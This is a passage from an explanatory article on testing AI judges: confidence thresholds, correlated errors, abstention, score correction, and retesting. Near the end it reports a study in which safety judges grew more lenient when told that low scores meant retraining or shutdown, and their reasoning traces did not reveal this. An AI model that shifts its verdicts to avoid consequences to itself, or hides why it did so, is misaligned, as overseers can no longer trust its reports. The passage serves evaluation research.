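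A second judge can help with those cases. Li and colleagues accepted JEV's verdict when its confidence was at least 0.9 and otherwise asked GPT-6 Astra. On 1,610 pairs, this combination sent 31.5% of cases to GPT-6 Astra and was 93.4% accurate, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 Astra alone. It cost 41% as much as using GPT-6 Astra for every case. On two new, harder sets, with a threshold chosen for each from 100 labelled pairs, the combination exactly matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy, but it sent 74% of cases to GPT-6 Astra and saved only a quarter of the fee.

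Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy when a verdict comes from habit. Among JEV's confident verdicts, 1.5% were wrong when the better answer was also the more elaborately written one, compared with 7.9% when the worse answer was more elaborate. A judge swayed by elaborate writing can still give confident verdicts, so a confidence threshold lets through some of the verdicts that an attention test is meant to stop.

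Second judges also share mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine judges. A standard formula converts this to an equivalent number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\rho}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. With the same correlation, two judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

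*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a system that accepts an AI judge's verdict if the judge is confident. Otherwise, the system searches the web and asks the judge again with the results. If the judge is still uncertain, the system sets the case aside for a person. The two confidence thresholds are set using labelled cases and are meant to keep the error rate among accepted verdicts below a chosen limit.

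The number of labels limits how low an error rate such a system can guarantee. If 5 of 100 accepted verdicts in the labelled set are wrong, the 95% upper limit on the true error rate is about 10%. With no errors in 100, the limit is still 3%, and lowering it to 1% requires 299 accepted verdicts with no errors. Strictly, the guarantee applies only to thresholds fixed in advance. Using the same labels to choose the best pair of thresholds from many weakens it, so Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that corrects for this.

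The guarantee applies to accepted verdicts as a group, not to each one. It also doesn't show that the judge attended to the cases. Judge A, which labels every answer "right", would meet a 15% error limit when 90% of answers are right, as long as it reported high confidence.

Human review costs the most per case. Flagged verdicts should contain a higher share of errors than a random sample, which may help reviewers because people tend to miss errors when they are rare. Reviewers should also check some unflagged verdicts, perhaps 200 a month, so that the company can estimate how many errors go unflagged.

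### Judges that don't use the option to abstain

Many developers let the judge itself decline to decide, with a verdict such as "not enough evidence". In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tested how well judges use this option in fact-checking. Each judge received a claim and the evidence, and could answer that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, is conflicting, or is insufficient.

One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted it for healthy people but included a qualification about prolonged use of N-95 masks by patients with lung disease. The dataset's label was "conflicting", but a panel of three models answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

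Xu then gave four newer judges 150 claims with that label. The main prompt contained a long description of when to answer "conflicting", an instruction not to reduce a mixed case to one side, and three worked examples. A neutral prompt only named and briefly explained the four verdicts.

| Judge | Picked a side, detailed prompt | Picked a side, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% |
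| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% |

The judges also picked a side on 9% to 29% of the 35 claims with insufficient evidence, even with the detailed prompt.

Inattention doesn't seem to explain most of this. In a separate request, Xu asked whether the evidence contained material on both sides, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had picked a side. They reported a conflict in only 8% and 12% of the cases where picking a side was correct. The other two judges did too poorly on a check of this question for their answers to count. But the request, like direct questions about pictures, may have drawn the judges' attention to a conflict they didn't register while grading.

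The exact rates depend on the dataset's labels, which are open to dispute. When two people reviewed 20 of the claims labeled "conflicting", there was no claim that both thought should keep that label.

Before relying on an abstention option, a developer should include cases where abstaining is correct in the qualification set and measure how often the judge abstains on them. Detailed instructions helped every judge in Xu's study. GPT-5.6 Terra improved further when it had to list the evidence for each side first, but the share of one-sided claims it labeled "conflicting" also rose from 9% to 20%.

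A confidence threshold is not a good substitute. The earlier panel's average confidence was almost the same when it wrongly picked a side (0.90) as when it was right to pick one (0.93). Its majority vote also discarded useful warnings. In 13 of 27 such errors, two judges outvoted a third that had declined to pick a side. Answering "conflicting" whenever any judge did raised the share of conflicts caught from 77% to 89%, but lowered accuracy on one-sided claims from 78% to 67%.

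### Correcting scores instead of flagging them

If a judge reads the case but gives the wrong weight to what it finds, the developer may be able to correct its scores. In *PRISM*, Yamamoto and Kuroki (2026) do this by changing the emphasis in the instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored a one-line summary of a football article 6 out of 10. The score fell to 5 when they told it to put more weight than usual on how much of the article's important content the summary included, and rose to 7 when they told it to put less.

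PRISM repeats this for several qualities and uses human ratings to learn which changes point towards people's judgments:

$$\hat{y} = s - \sum_k \beta_k \Delta_k$$

Here $s$ is the ordinary score, $\Delta_k$ is the change caused by instruction $k$, and the $\beta$'s are weights fitted to the human ratings. If people care more about coverage than the judge does, the correction lowers the summary's score towards 5.

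The next table shows the average rank correlation with human ratings, on material left out of the fitting.

| Material | Judge | Ordinary score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | JEV | 0.459 | 0.599 |
| Stories | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.462 | 0.546 |
| News summaries | JEV | 0.654 | 0.705 |
| News summaries | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.693 | 0.706 |

On four more benchmarks, the gains were too small to distinguish from zero. For stories, the method also requires 41 scores where an ordinary judge requires one, and each correction relied on human ratings of roughly 840 stories. The correction must be fitted separately for each new judge.

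PRISM can't correct verdicts that come from a judge's priors. If a judge ignores the stories, each change of emphasis will shift every story's score by the same amount or not at all, so the correction won't change the ranking. A developer should therefore run swap tests before paying for the ratings.

### When to repeat the tests

A new model or prompt is a reason to repeat the qualification tests, but less visible changes, such as a new hosting service, can also be. Xu ran gpt-oss-120b through two hosting services with the same prompt and claims, and the verdicts differed on 22% of 279 claims. Some of that may be ordinary variation between runs, which Xu didn't measure. But 28 verdicts changed from picking a side to "conflicting" and only 5 changed the other way, so the difference wasn't purely random.

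A change in the cases can invalidate a threshold even if the judge stays the same. Li and colleagues used 96 pairs, only 32 of them from the harder of two benchmarks, to choose one threshold for passing cases from JEV to GPT-5.6 Sol. On new pairs, the combination was 0.8 points more accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol alone on the easier benchmark and 4.8 points less accurate on the harder one. A company whose users start asking harder questions could lose accuracy in the same way.

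The 800 qualification calls are cheap enough to rerun every month, and comparing verdicts case by case will reveal changes that cancel out in the average. If the kind of case has changed, the company also needs new edited cases and new labels.

### What weakens the tests in use

A judge may grade differently when told the consequences of its verdicts. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three judges mark 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. They varied one passage in the instructions, which said that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to release to millions of users. A neutral version mentioned no consequences.

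The judges usually became more lenient, even when warned of a wide release. In the largest highlighted shift, the share of subtly harmful responses that DeepSeek-R1-32B marked unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. A keyword search of 4,560 reasoning traces from that model found no mention of the consequences, so reading the traces would not have exposed the problem.

The typical effect was small. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts towards leniency of 2.2 to 3.5 points across two safety benchmarks, but averaging their detailed results gives shifts of only 0.3 to 2.6 points in the same direction. Some of the leniency was an improvement, because the judges had been marking some safe responses as unsafe.

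The simplest remedy is to tell the judge nothing about the consequences. Gupta and colleagues suggest this blind evaluation but didn't test it, and the judge may still infer a case's importance from its content. The company should at least use identical instructions for planted and live cases, and run the qualification set with and without a sentence about consequences to see whether that sentence affects its judge.

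Another problem is that test cases can look unlike real ones, even when a developer builds them from live answers. To check for this, the developer can have the language model that made the test edits also make a harmless edit of about the same size to each case. If the judge marks down both versions, it is reacting to signs of editing. The developer can also ask another model to tell edited cases from untouched ones, and rewrite the edits if that model does much better than chance.

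The tests also become less informative when developers train judges to pass them. Such training can be worthwhile, as in Park and colleagues' work on pictures. But a judge trained until it rejects every altered figure may have learned either to check figures or only to recognise the editing model's style.

Choosing among prompts can inflate the results even without any training. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts, each of which really misses 10% of defects, on the same 50 planted items. The best prompt has about a 50% chance of missing no more than one, which would make its miss rate appear to be 2% or less.

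A judge may learn to catch only the kinds of edits it was trained on, so the best remedy is to keep some tests out of both training and prompt selection. These should differ in kind from the tests used to improve the judge. If a judge trained on altered figures also detects a swapped source document or a missing step in a proof, it has probably learned more than the training edits. Once the developer has used the held-back tests to choose between judges, they are no longer independent evidence about the chosen judge, so the next round needs new ones.
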